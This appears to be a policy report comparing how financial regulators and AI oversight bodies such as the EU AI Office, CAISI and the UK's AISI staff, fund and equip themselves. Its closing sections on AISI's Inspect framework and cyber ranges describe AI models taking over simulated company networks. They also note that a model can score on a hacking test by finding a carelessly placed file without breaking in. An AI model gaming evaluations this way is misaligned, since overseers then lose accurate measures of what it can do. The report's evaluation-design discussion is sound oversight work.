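Published staff counts for the European Commission's AI Office can seem contradictory because some cover the whole office and others cover only certain units. In autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In 2026 the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the total was over 140, with more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On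 30 July that year, a Commission official gave a total of 145, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A day or two later, Politis reported a combined total of 71 for the two units.

The July figures add up to 72, so the two late counts agree to within one person. Either the safety unit shrank slightly after Virkkunen's reply or the Commission counted it differently. A widely repeated estimate that only "about 35" people work on enforcement came from Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI, and it matches the size of the compliance team alone. Whether the safety unit counts as enforcement depends on the definition, but its members assess how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a case against a developer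 would be hard to bring without them. A better estimate of the number of people enforcing the rules on AI models is therefore about 70, half of whom work mainly on the technical side.

The EU AI Office faces the same problem the SEC had in deciding where to place technical staff. The people who can test a model are largely in one unit, and the people who know the compliance rules are in another. SEC examiners found it useful to have mathematicians sitting beside them. The AI Office has only been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how well its two units work together.

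The total number of staff grew by about 20 between autumn 2025 and July 2026. Hiring therefore fell well short of the 35 planned for the last months of 2025 alone, unless many people left in the meantime. The Commission has since advertised contract posts in both units. It also proposed 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, which must be the "approximately 40" additional positions that Politis reported. Contract posts let the Commission recruit for specific skills, but temporary contracts are less attractive to people who already have permanent jobs. If all the new posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

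### CAISSI: six teams and no vacancies

According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, CAISSI had six teams, none of which was hiring. The teams covered the security of AI agents, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, the assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. The only opening the page listed was a fellowship programme run through the National Academies, which places researchers with the applied systems team and takes applications twice a year.

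Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, although arrangements for non-employees can be more flexible. The citizenship rule limits recruitment less for an American agency than for a European one, because the US has a larger AI workforce. It still excludes many researchers from abroad who work at the leading American laboratories.

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) cap the top band for professional staff at $197,200. Senior federal scientists can earn up to $228,000 under a separate system. If CAISSI's evaluators are on the ordinary bands, an SEC data scientist doing broadly similar work in the same city could earn over $90,000 more. The comparison is uncertain because NIST's careers page does not list pay for CAISSI's staff, and some may have their own pay arrangements. CAISSI is not recruiting at the moment,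 so no pay scale would currently help it attract staff.

A freeze like this also affects existing staff. Evaluators leave for laboratories or finish their terms, and their skills quickly become outdated because the best models change every few months. NIST's public descriptions of the centre's teams do not include a staff total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's workforce is stable or shrinking.

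### Which measures brought people in, and which kept them

AISI's combination of an allowance, class approvals and openness to foreign candidates is the approach most likely to have raised recruitment. The EU AI Office wanted many of the same people in the same years, but lacked those freedoms and fell behind its own target. AISI also had more money and introduced its measures at nearly the same time, so it is not possible to say how much each contributed. The allowance and the wider pool probably did more than the exemption from open competition, because an exemption speeds up an offer without making it more attractive. At the SEC, selective testing and a challenging technical job evidently drew capable people to Kurtas's unit, though only a few at a time, and personal recommendations produced far more hires per applicant than advertising did.

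The SEC's separate pay scale has the longest record on retention. Turnover stayed low for over a decade, whether morale was good or bad, and rose sharply only when the government encouraged people to leave. This is reasonable evidence that the pay scale helps keep staff, but not proof, because no comparison group shows what would have happened on ordinary federal pay. AISI has published no comparable turnover data. The main test of its technical allowance will come when fixed-term appointments end, since an allowance that attracts a researcher for two years may be too small to keep one who has become more valuable to a laboratory.

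Nobody has measured whether the SEC's legal exceptions shortened hiring, whether one- or two-year Wall Street postings left lasting knowledge, or whether specialists do better work in a central unit than beside investigators. An AI oversight body could learn about its own hiring by recording, from the start, the dates when a manager asked to fill each post, when the candidate accepted and when that person left.

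## How regulators are funded and how capacity is lost

The SEC's long run of low turnover ended in 2025, when the government offered staff incentives to leave. The CFTC lost a larger share of its staff that year, and FINRA also offered buyouts, although the three bodies are funded differently. Who pays for a regulator and who decides how much it can spend are separate choices.

### Four ways to pay for a market regulator

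On paper, the SEC adds nothing to the federal deficit. Stock exchanges and FINRA pay it a small fee on sales of listed shares and stock options, then recover the money from brokers, who usually pass the cost on to customers. At the early 2025 rate of $27.80 per million dollars, an investor selling $10,000 of shares paid about 28 cents. But Congress decides how much the SEC can spend each year, by passing a law called an appropriation. The SEC must then charge fees "designed to recover the costs" of that amount, according to the text of the Dodd-Frank Act in the University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Section 991*.

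The fee rate varies widely. The SEC can change it only after Congress passes a full-year appropriation, which Congress has done on time four times in four decades, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025). In May 2024 the SEC raised the rate from $8 to $27.80. A year later it had already collected its whole budget and cut the rate to zero. In April 2026 it set the rate at $20.60, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Adjusts Section 31 Transaction Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). None of these changes affected what the SEC could spend. When trading booms, the SEC has more to watch and the fee brings in more money, but the law requires the SEC to lower the fee rather than use the extra money to hire staff.

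The CFTC relies on general appropriations and charges fees only for registration. The House usually funds it through the agriculture bill, and the Senate through the bill that funds the Treasury and the White House, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) explains. The CFTC has again asked for a transaction fee. Without one, any increase in its funding adds to the deficit. Lawmakers have refused the fee before, and Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) predicted that the chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee would be hard to persuade.

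FINRA does not need Congress to approve its spending. According to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), about two thirds of its revenue comes from charges based on member firms' income, trading volume and number of registered staff. Most of the rest comes from fees for services such as registration and exams. FINRA also fines its members, but it budgets as if it will collect no fines. Its board must separately approve any use of fine money, for purposes such as technology projects and training, and FINRA does not consider fines when setting pay. These rules matter because an enforcer that needed fines to cover its payroll would have a reason to seek them. The board that approves the budget includes both public members and representatives of the firms that fund FINRA.

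The FCA charges the firms it regulates yearly levies, and Parliament does not vote on the amount. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation considered a similar system for the SEC, in which firms would pay according to measures such as size or trading volume. It expected the system to provide steady income but warned that the charges could deter new firms and raise concerns about the SEC's independence.

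After Dodd-Frank required the SEC to write more than 100 rules and create five new offices, InvestmentNews' *Memo to Congress* urged lawmakers to let the agency fund itself. Under this proposal, the SEC would still have sent Congress a budget every year, but Congress would no longer have set the amount. Instead, Congress kept control of the budget and gave the SEC a small fund of its own.

### The SEC's technology reserve fund

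A large data system takes years to build, but the SEC learns its budget one year at a time, often several months late. The Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC put up to $50 million a year from registration fees into a reserve fund, hold up to $100 million there and spend it without annual approval from Congress, so managers could commit money to a project without waiting for the next appropriation. According to *SEC Budget Proposal* (2017), the SEC had spent more than $205 million from the fund on its website and internal computer systems since the 2012 fiscal year. That was roughly $40 million a year, a small part of the agency's budget.

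Republican lawmakers soon tried to take the reserve fund away from the SEC. The House Appropriations Committee targeted it in June 2015, calling it a "slush fund", and a bill by Representative Jeb Hensarling would also have abolished it (*Dodd-Frank Overhaul Could Eliminate SEC's Reserve Fund Spending*, Bloomberg Law, 2016). President Trump then asked Congress to end the fund three years in a row (*Trump Again Targets SEC's $50M Reserve Fund For Cuts*, Law360). The White House budget office argued that the SEC was using an emergency reserve as an extension of its regular budget and should have to ask Congress for the money (*White House, SEC Diverge on Reserve Fund Use*, Thomson Reuters).

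The SEC did use the fund for ordinary upgrades, as the budget office said, but the Dodd-Frank Act let it spend whatever it "determines is necessary to carry out the functions of the Commission" and did not restrict the money to emergencies. The underlying disagreement was over whether an agency should have any money that Congress does not control each year.

In July 2025, Congress closed the fund and sent its balance to the Treasury as part of that year's large tax and spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III* (2025). The fund had protected technology projects from late budgets for well over a decade. It had $56 million available in September 2024, and the Congressional Budget Office expected closing it to save $448 million over ten years.

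### More markets for the CFTC, fewer people

The CFTC had a budget of $97 million and 437 staff in 2007, according to *The facts speak* (2026), written by a former head of the agency who now works for FIA, the futures industry's trade association. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made the CFTC responsible for overseeing most of the market in swaps, private contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to something like an interest rate. Crypto trading and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have since added to its work.

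The CFTC's budget was $365 million in fiscal year 2026, nearly four times the 2007 figure without adjusting for inflation. But at the end of fiscal year 2025, in September, it had the equivalent of about 556 full-time staff, only 27% more than in 2007.

The markets have grown faster than that. The number of listed futures and options contracts has risen by 167% since 2024. For nearly three decades the CFTC oversaw between 12 and 18 exchanges, but by the 2025 fiscal year it oversaw 23, with 13 more applications pending. The margin traders post as security against losses, a rough measure of the risk in these markets, has grown by 177% in ten years. Exchanges can certify many new contracts themselves, but CFTC staff still have to check each one against the law's 23 core principles and watch the trading for manipulation. FIA concedes that software now does more of the surveillance, but argues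 that people must still judge the results. FIA's members would benefit from a CFTC with enough staff to process applications quickly, though the growth in the number of exchanges is not in dispute.

For 2027 the CFTC requested $410 million and 14 more posts, which would bring the total to 650. That implies about 636 funded posts in 2026, 80 more than the number of people on the payroll in September 2025. The agency would have to fill those vacancies before the new posts made any difference, so it has a hiring problem as well as a funding one.

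The CFTC's shortages are also uneven. The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) rated the agency's information security as effective. But the chief risk officer had left in March 2023, and a single employee was overseeing risk management across the agency.

The CFTC's whistleblower programme uses one fund to pay people who report misconduct and the employees who process their claims. The CFTC tops up the fund with penalties, but only if the fund holds less than $100 million when a penalty comes in. Awards take priority over staff costs, so a few large awards could leave nothing for staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for staff costs in 2021, but that arrangement expired on 30 September 2025. If awards now empty the fund, the whistleblower office will have to close until another penalty arrives. Fines are a poor way to pay for permanent staff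 because tips and penalties arrive on different timetables.

### The departures of 2025 and 2026

| Regulator | Earlier size | Before the 2025 cuts | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | About 3,600 staff (2008) | About 5,000 staff (mid-2024) | About 4,000 staff (January 2026); $2.149 billion (fiscal 2026) |
| CFTC | 437 staff; $97 million (2007) | About 708 staff (September 2024) | About 556 staff (September 2025); $365 million (fiscal 2026) |
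| FINRA | 3,736 posts; $989 million in operating costs (2021) | 4,382 posts; $1.37 billion (2025 budget) | 3,812 posts; $1.22 billion (2026 budget) |

Of the 871 people who left the SEC in the 2025 fiscal year, 430 took early retirement or a separation payment and 169 took deferred resignation, a government-wide offer of several months' paid leave before leaving. The other 272 left in the ordinary way. The federal personnel office made the deferred resignation offer directly to every SEC employee, without direction from the SEC's managers. In September 2025 the SEC made a second round of offers to supervisors in most divisions and to everyone in its information technology office. Another 42 people had left by February 2026.

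The CFTC's workforce shrank proportionally more, by about 21.5% in the same fiscal year. A former enforcement counsel at the exchange group CME, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*, said the loss of staff and expertise had put the agency "in kind of a tough spot".

GAO found that SEC employees with 20 or more years of service were especially likely to take the buyouts. More than half of the 61 employees it interviewed said departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise. One described many "single points of failure", meaning subjects that only one person understood. Another said people who took deferred resignation left within seven days, with little time to hand over their work. The division that regulates investment funds reported losing expertise in writing rules and in the main law on those funds. A supervisor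 elsewhere in the agency said a manager had cut the team's target for reviewing company disclosures by 20%.

These are accounts of lost experience from a small group that GAO did not choose to represent the whole agency, so they do not establish that the SEC has become worse at analyzing trading algorithms. But the budget figures suggest some reason to worry. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), the SEC planned for 171 full-time equivalents in its information technology office, down from 222 in 2024. Its economics division was to fall from 194 to 169.

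The SEC had difficulty replacing the people who left. It was already under a hiring freeze for budget reasons when the president froze hiring across the government in January 2025. By July 2025 it had asked for exemptions for only 18 posts, half of them two-year accounting fellowships. It also made 88 temporary promotions, each limited to 120 days, which moved experienced staff into urgent jobs but added nobody to the workforce.

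### The agencies' case for being smaller

SEC chair Atkins (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Appropriations Subcommittee*, said the SEC had about 3,600 employees when he left as a commissioner in 2008 and had since grown to about 5,000, plus 2,000 contractors. He wanted to review technology contracts and remove duplication. He also planned to close a financial technology office that had employed eight people in 2024, arguing that the whole agency should understand innovation. The SEC said a flat budget of $2.149 billion would give it about $100 million more than its reduced workforce needed. It suggested the extra money could help it absorb the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors.

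This argument is partly persuasive, because headcount is a crude measure of capacity and better software can replace some routine work. But the 2008 staffing level is an awkward benchmark, because an agency of roughly that size took months to explain the 2010 Flash Crash. Atkins himself told the senators that many of the vacancies needed filling.

In 2026, the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, made the narrower claim that automation and AI had made his agency more efficient, but told Congress that it still needed more money, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Requests Budget Increase, Defends Enforcement Record*. FINRA also cited technology and efficiency when it merged departments and offered buyouts. None of the three regulators has published a comparison of results before and after the cuts that would test these claims.

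The SEC's budget may soon shrink along with its staff. It asked for $1.9 billion for 2027, 11% less than the year before, according to a Roll Call story carried on ArcaMax. Its enforcement programme cost $694 million in 2025, and the administration expected that to fall to $607 million in 2026 and then rise to $634 million in 2027 (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026)).

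### What protected technical work

None of the three American funding designs protected staff in 2025. The SEC lost nearly a fifth of its staff even though its budget was flat and it had more money than its remaining workforce needed. FINRA cut its budgeted posts by 13% for 2026, although it expected its reserves to grow by $165 million that year, and it returned $150 million in fees to members over two years. A shortage of money does not explain either reduction. The SEC's losses resulted from a political decision to shrink the federal workforce, and funding the agency through fees on share trades did not prevent them.

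FINRA better protected its technology spending. Its budget for one-off projects, many of them technical, stayed at $140 million in 2025 and 2026 while operating costs fell by about a tenth. Technology also accounts for 30% of its operating budget, or about $367 million, slightly more than the CFTC spends in total. FINRA aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve, so a bad year for trading need not stop a project halfway through.

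FINRA gives up some independence from industry in return. Firms that help oversee its budget can press for rebates when the money might otherwise go to better surveillance. FINRA's rebates do not prove that this happened, since its fee income had been higher than expected and it is supposed to break even. The SEC's design keeps firms away from the budget but lets Congress punish or reward the agency each year. The FCA's levies avoid that annual vote without letting a trade body decide the budget, which makes its design the best of the four for multi-year technical work, though it still depends on the government being willing not to interfere.

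### Budgets and independence at the AI bodies

CAISSI has no fee income or reserve. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At the Commerce Department's top professional salary, $10 million would pay about 50 people, with nothing left for benefits or computing. The SEC's economics division alone costs nearly nine times CAISSI's allocation.

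CAISI's leadership has been just as unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while continuing to run NIST. Commerce officials told Axios that Fall's appointment was always temporary and that they expected to name a successor within weeks, but they had not named one by 8 November.

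In June, reports emerged that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the work continue and, where possible, to allow publication. Budd (2026) noted that the president had just ordered a separate, classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the National Security Agency in a leading role. He wanted the two efforts coordinated, and he praised the centre's public findings about security flaws in Chinese models. Congress was still asking about the halt in August. The halt does not seem to have covered everything, because the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model from June, is public.

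Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think access to the president's circle could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both are possible, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. So far, though, the centre has published less, and no budget increase is publicly known. More funding, or a published evaluation that embarrassed a leading American developer, would be good evidence for the favourable view.

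The UK's AISI began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cited in autumn 2025. The comparison is only approximate because the British figure was start-up money. AISI's budget comes from the government, and a minister who lost interest could shrink it without repealing any law. The EU AI Office has legal duties that would be harder to abandon, but its extra posts depend on the EU budget.

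New York has chosen a model closer to the FCA's. Under the RAISE Act, large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must pay a proportional share of the cost of administering the law, according to Davis Polk. The Department of Financial Services will calculate the charges. A company that does not pay can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus fees and costs, in addition to what it owes. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, at most 0.2% of its revenue.

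Because payment is compulsory and the state sets the amount, developers cannot cut off the office's money when they dislike its findings. But the money will come from very few companies, and each will have good reason to lobby for a small office. The department would be wise to publish the office's costs and staffing from its first year, so that legislators can tell whether lower charges come from efficiency or from leaving technical jobs empty.

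## Buying and building analysis tools

In November 2011, a little over a year after the Flash Crash report, the SEC sought bids to supply market data and the software to analyze it. Its staff were mainly using daily files of trades and quotes, which showed only the best prices at each venue. According to IR Magazine's *New system to allow commission to analyze data*, the SEC wanted a system for up to 100 users that could store three years of data, handle hundreds of queries a day and analyze trading at one-millisecond intervals.

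On 7 June 2012 the SEC chose Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm in New Jersey with 45 employees. The first year cost $2.5 million, according to the SEC's award notice, *Market Data Solution* (2012). By early 2013, about seven months later, SEC staff were using the system, called the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS).

Tradeworx could deliver quickly because it had already built such a system for its own trading. Gregg Berman, who led the project, said the SEC needed a supplier with a system "ready out of the box", according to American Banker's *SEC to Monitor Stock Markets in Real Time*. The SEC had considered building its own database, but expected that to take several years and cost millions of dollars more.

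### How MIDAS works

Most investors follow the consolidated tape, the public record of trades and of the best bid and offer on each exchange. The tape leaves out orders waiting at worse prices, and when MIDAS started, the tape also left out most trades of fewer than 100 shares. MIDAS adds the detailed feeds that 13 stock exchanges sell to market makers and high-frequency firms, along with data on options and futures. The feeds include new orders, changes to existing orders, cancellations and trades, all timestamped to the microsecond.

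An analyst can use these messages to rebuild an order book as it stood at any moment. The software starts with an empty book, adds each new order at its price, and reduces or removes the order when a later message reports a trade or cancellation. The SEC's *MIDAS* (2024) reports a daily intake of about 1 billion records. A single analysis can cover thousands of stocks over six months or a year and use about 100 billion records.

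Tradeworx hosted all this on cloud servers. SEC staff logged in from their desks and could run a large job on many servers at once. Berman told an industry conference in 2013 that the SEC had no hardware to support, no software to upgrade and no data feeds to handle, according to FinTech Futures' *Market surveillance*.

Charles Collver, an economist in Berman's office, said a year later that the data on an event like the Flash Crash could now be gathered and organized in a few days at most (Flanagan (2014), in *SEC Has MIDAS Touch*). He also described using MIDAS to study "mini flash crashes", in which a single stock drops 3% or 5% within seconds and then recovers. The SEC still needed time to reach conclusions it was willing to publish. After prices swung violently on 24 August 2015, its staff did not issue their main research note until December, according to the list of studies in the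 SEC's *Research and Analysis*.

### A study of cancelled orders

The SEC's *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* (2013) is a good example of what MIDAS made possible. SEC staff wanted to know how much of the displayed buying and selling interest turned into trades. For 12 exchanges, they counted the shares in every displayed limit order, at any price, and the shares that traded during normal continuous trading. If traders post orders for 10,000 shares and 320 of those shares trade, the ratio is 3.2%.

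In the second quarter of 2013, an average of about 3% of the company shares that traders posted in orders were actually traded. For exchange-traded products, such as the fund SPY, the average was only 0.24%. Traders cancelled the rest or let the orders expire at the end of the day.

The staff had an innocent explanation for the difference. A fund's value depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so a trader quoting a price for the fund may have to replace the order whenever one of those shares moves. A regulator that treated a high cancellation rate as evidence of spoofing would therefore keep accusing people who were trading funds normally.

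The SEC also studied how long orders lasted, because some people wanted a rule requiring every order to stay in place for a minimum time. Its staff found that at least some traders could reach the vast majority of quotes before the sender cancelled them. This weakens the claim that most quotes are illusory, although "some traders" might mean only the fastest firms.

Even detailed data could mislead the staff. Suppose ten traders each bid for 100 shares at $25. An eleventh joins them, and then one of the original ten cancels. The total rises from 1,000 shares to 1,100 and falls back, so it looks as if one trader placed an order and quickly withdrew it, when two different traders acted. Berman used this example to explain the weakness of the consolidated tape. Feeds from the New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchange Amex had a similar problem because they gave totals at each price instead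 of individual orders. The SEC removed three measures for those two exchanges from its public charts, including the ratio of cancellations to trades, according to its *Market Activity Report Methodology*.

### What MIDAS cannot do

MIDAS does not identify customers. An analyst may see large orders appear and disappear just before the price moves, but cannot tell whether one trader or several sent them. To find out, the SEC has to request records from brokers or use the Consolidated Audit Trail, which did not exist when MIDAS started. MIDAS also cannot follow an order from the customer through one or more brokers to an exchange, as the SEC acknowledged in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

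The data also omit orders in dark pools, which are private venues that do not display orders, but include the completed trades. SEC economists put alternative trading systems, a wider category that includes dark pools, at 10% to 15% of all trading, with roughly another 17% taking place off exchanges in other ways. American Banker estimated that dark pools handled about a third of all trading, but it had probably counted all off-exchange trading as dark pools.

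Berman said the SEC would use MIDAS to study how markets work, not to watch them continuously, although press reports also described it as a way to monitor the market in real time. He thought the hard part was telling abnormal events from merely uncommon ones. If the SEC flagged the most unusual 0.1% of a billion daily records, it would have a million events to review. At one minute each, that would take more than 2,000 people working an eight-hour day.

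### The objection to Tradeworx

David Lauer, who had worked for other high-speed trading firms, told a Senate subcommittee that the SEC's arrangement with Tradeworx reminded him of "the fox guarding the hen house". *To Regulate Rapid Traders, S.E.C. Turns to One of Them* (2012) reported the replies. Berman said that the SEC was buying only data feeds, which would be the same from any supplier. Manoj Narang, Tradeworx's chief executive, argued that bogus data would be obvious and that only high-speed trading firms had the necessary technology. The TRADE reported that Tradeworx could not see how the SEC used the system.

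The brokerage Themis Trading, a persistent critic of high-frequency trading, asked why the SEC had not hired a more independent firm, such as the data company Nanex (Themis Trading's *We Have Some Questions For The SEC On Their New Surveillance Plans* (2013)). It also asked why publicly available feeds cost so much. The complaint about price seems weaker, since processing a billion messages a day correctly is difficult and $2.5 million is a small expense for a national regulator.

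Berman's answer on bias was reasonable, because the SEC could compare a sample of the data with what the exchanges had sent. But he did not address the risk that the SEC would become unable to switch suppliers. In June 2017 the SEC announced that it intended to give Tradeworx a new contract without open competition. The SEC's *Intent to Sole Source MIDAS* (2017) justified this on the grounds that only Tradeworx could provide time-stamped data going back to 2008. Rivals had one week to show that they held identical historical data. Anyone with the right skills could in principle have provided the service when the SEC first rented it, but five years later the accumulated data had made Tradeworx irreplaceable.

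MayStreet, a market-data company, later bought the part of Tradeworx's former technology business that ran MIDAS and took over the SEC contract in November 2019, according to Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* (2019). It kept the existing storage and user software at first, so the handover need not have disrupted the SEC's work. Because MayStreet sold data and did not trade, the change resolved Lauer's original objection, but it resulted from a sale between two companies.

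### ARTEMIS and NEAT

The SEC built its own tools for jobs that depended on its investigators' methods. ARTEMIS, the Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metric Investigation System, is used to find people who repeatedly trade just before corporate news. SEC staff developed it to combine past trades, account holders' details and other records, and to compare many traders and companies over long periods, according to New England Biz Law Update.

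Repetition matters because a single well-timed purchase may be luck. Suppose an innocent trader has a 1 in 20 chance of happening to buy before any given takeover. Out of a million such traders, 50,000 would look suspicious after one deal, 125 would have bought before three deals out of three, and probably none before five out of five. But a trader who specializes in guessing takeovers will legally buy many targets, so a pattern found by ARTEMIS is a reason to investigate, not proof of insider trading.

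By 2016 ARTEMIS was searching about 10 billion rows of blue sheets, the trade records that the SEC requests from brokers. Some of the records were 15 years old. Fortune reported that the SEC had gathered them piecemeal for earlier investigations, so a trader whose records it had never requested would not show up. The SEC also bought software, giving Palantir a five-year, $90 million contract in 2015 for a program that finds links between people and organizations. That averages $18 million a year, about seven times the first-year price of MIDAS.

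NEAT, the National Exam Analytics Tool, began in the SEC's Chicago office. Examiners there used to copy an investment adviser's trade blotter, its log of trades, into a spreadsheet that could hold only a few weeks of data. An experienced colleague then spent days searching it for patterns. Examiners elsewhere checked a sample of trades. The Chicago team moved its data into an off-the-shelf database, which the SEC's quantitative analysts and IT office later turned into a much more powerful program, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*.

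From about 2013, NEAT could run around fifty tests on an adviser's complete records. Examiners can use it to look for cherry-picking, in which an adviser buys shares, waits to see how the price moves, then assigns the profitable trades to a favored account. A sign of this is an account whose new purchases gain value on the first day far more often than other clients' purchases do. SEC chair Mary Jo White said staff had used NEAT to examine 17 million transactions in 36 hours (WatersTechnology's *SEC Chair White Emphasizes Technology Agenda for 2014*).

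The SEC hosts and runs NEAT itself but buys the market data. According to the SEC's *National Exam Analytic Tool (NEAT) Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2025), examiners load up to 25 million transactions, and the program converts different firms' formats into one. It then compares the firm's records with historical prices from a commercial supplier and lists conflicts and gaps. Examiners can overrule its interpretation of a field. The price check can expose an invented price, but not a trade that the adviser left out of the file.

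Pete Driscoll, who ran the examinations programme, said that for once the government had a better tool than industry. He was judging his own project, and nobody seems to have tested the claim, but the wide use of NEAT inside the SEC suggests that staff found it useful.

### Commercial surveillance in Australia and at the CFTC

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) wanted live monitoring, which MIDAS was not meant to provide. It had taken over market supervision from Australia's main exchange in August 2010, using a commercial system called SMARTS that was designed for a single market. Within about two years, ASIC decided to replace SMARTS because a second exchange had opened and high-frequency trading was growing.

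In December 2012, after a competitive tender, ASIC chose First Derivatives, which sold software to trading firms. The government had set aside A$43.7 million over four years for the surveillance system, investigative tools, a portal for market firms and a case management system. The surveillance system, Market Analysis Intelligence (MAI), started on 25 November 2013 and cost about A$5 million less than budgeted. ASIC said the launch was on schedule, although iTnews' *ASIC upgrades market surveillance systems* had earlier reported a plan to adopt the software by the middle of the year.

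ASIC's MAI system monitors shares and futures as they trade, searches for links between traders and can handle a billion messages a day. Some analyses took less than a minute, according to WatersTechnology's *ASIC Implements First Derivatives Surveillance System*. First Derivatives hosted the system in Australian data centres, while ASIC operated it and kept control of the data. First Derivatives also supplied Macquarie Securities and parts of two large Australian banks, so ASIC, like the SEC, shared a supplier with the industry it oversaw.

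It is unclear whether MAI caught more misconduct than the old system. In the second half of 2011, under the old system, ASIC had 20,029 surveillance alerts. Only 131 matters needed further consideration, and ASIC referred 23 for investigation, or about one for every 870 alerts (Mondo Visione's *ASIC Releases Third Market Supervision Report* (2012)). ASIC's launch announcement gave MAI's cost and capacity but no comparable detection figures, so it is documented only that MAI worked and cost less than planned.

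The CFTC waited much longer. It bought Nasdaq's surveillance software in August 2025, fifteen years after a crash that started in the futures market. It was still using a system from the 1990s at the time. Acting chair Caroline Pham said the software would give the agency automated alerts for the first time, according to Finadium's *CFTC boosts market surveillance with Nasdaq tech*.

A year later Kalshi, a prediction market that the CFTC regulates, agreed to use the same Nasdaq platform. The deal covers formatting Kalshi's data for the CFTC (Chmiel (2026), in *Kalshi Adopts Nasdaq Surveillance Platform Already Used by the CFTC*). A common system makes it easier to share data, but the regulator and the exchange may miss the same things, and exchange staff could learn what triggers the regulator's alerts. The CFTC can reduce the second risk by keeping its alert settings secret.

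### Inspect and AISI's simulated networks

AISI built Inspect, its own software for running model evaluations, and released it as open source in 2024, so anyone can use, check and change it.

To build a test in Inspect, an evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way to score the outcome. A simple hacking task might be to find a secret phrase stored on another computer. Inspect passes the model's commands to isolated virtual machines and returns their output until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, messages or cost. The scorer then checks the phrase. Repeating the test gives a success rate and a log of every message and command. Evaluators need to read those logs, because a model that finds the phrase in a carelessly placed file gets the same score as one that breaks in.

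AISI's cyber ranges are larger tests of this kind. Each is a simulated company network that the model has to take over by combining several break-ins. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had hardened that network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

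A set-up error also gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence that they can take over a hardened network from that position, but weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and had no defenders responding to the attack. Turning off safeguards makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it reveals little about what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities.

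Mistakes in a test can also make a model look safer than it is. If a virtual machine lacks a standard program, or the time limit is too short, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. A broken market-data feed usually leaves an obvious gap, but a failed hacking attempt looks much the same whether the model or the test was at fault. Evaluators can guard against this by first having a person or another program solve the task in the same environment.

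Repeated runs don't remove the problem either. Ten successes out of ten on one network give a good estimate for that network, but the evaluator has still tested only one. NIST advises evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model for analyzing results. Such a model can separate variation between runs from variation between tasks, which a single percentage can't do.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, has published mostly evaluations and guidance, and less software for others to run. Some of its technical capacity comes from partners. It has run joint tests with AISI and signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyze sensitive data without handing over a copy. It also agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration when federal agencies buy AI. These arrangements give the small centre access to more expertise, but it still needs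 enough staff to check its partners' work.

### What to own and how long it lasts

A regulator can safely rent computers and ordinary user software, and pay a supplier to collect standard data. The SEC got MIDAS this way within months, at a first-year price equal to a quarter of CAISSI's annual allocation. A regulator should own, or have a contractual right to copy, the historical data and the record of how the supplier processed them. If the 2012 contract had required Tradeworx to hand over its full archive in a documented format, the SEC could have had a real choice in 2017.

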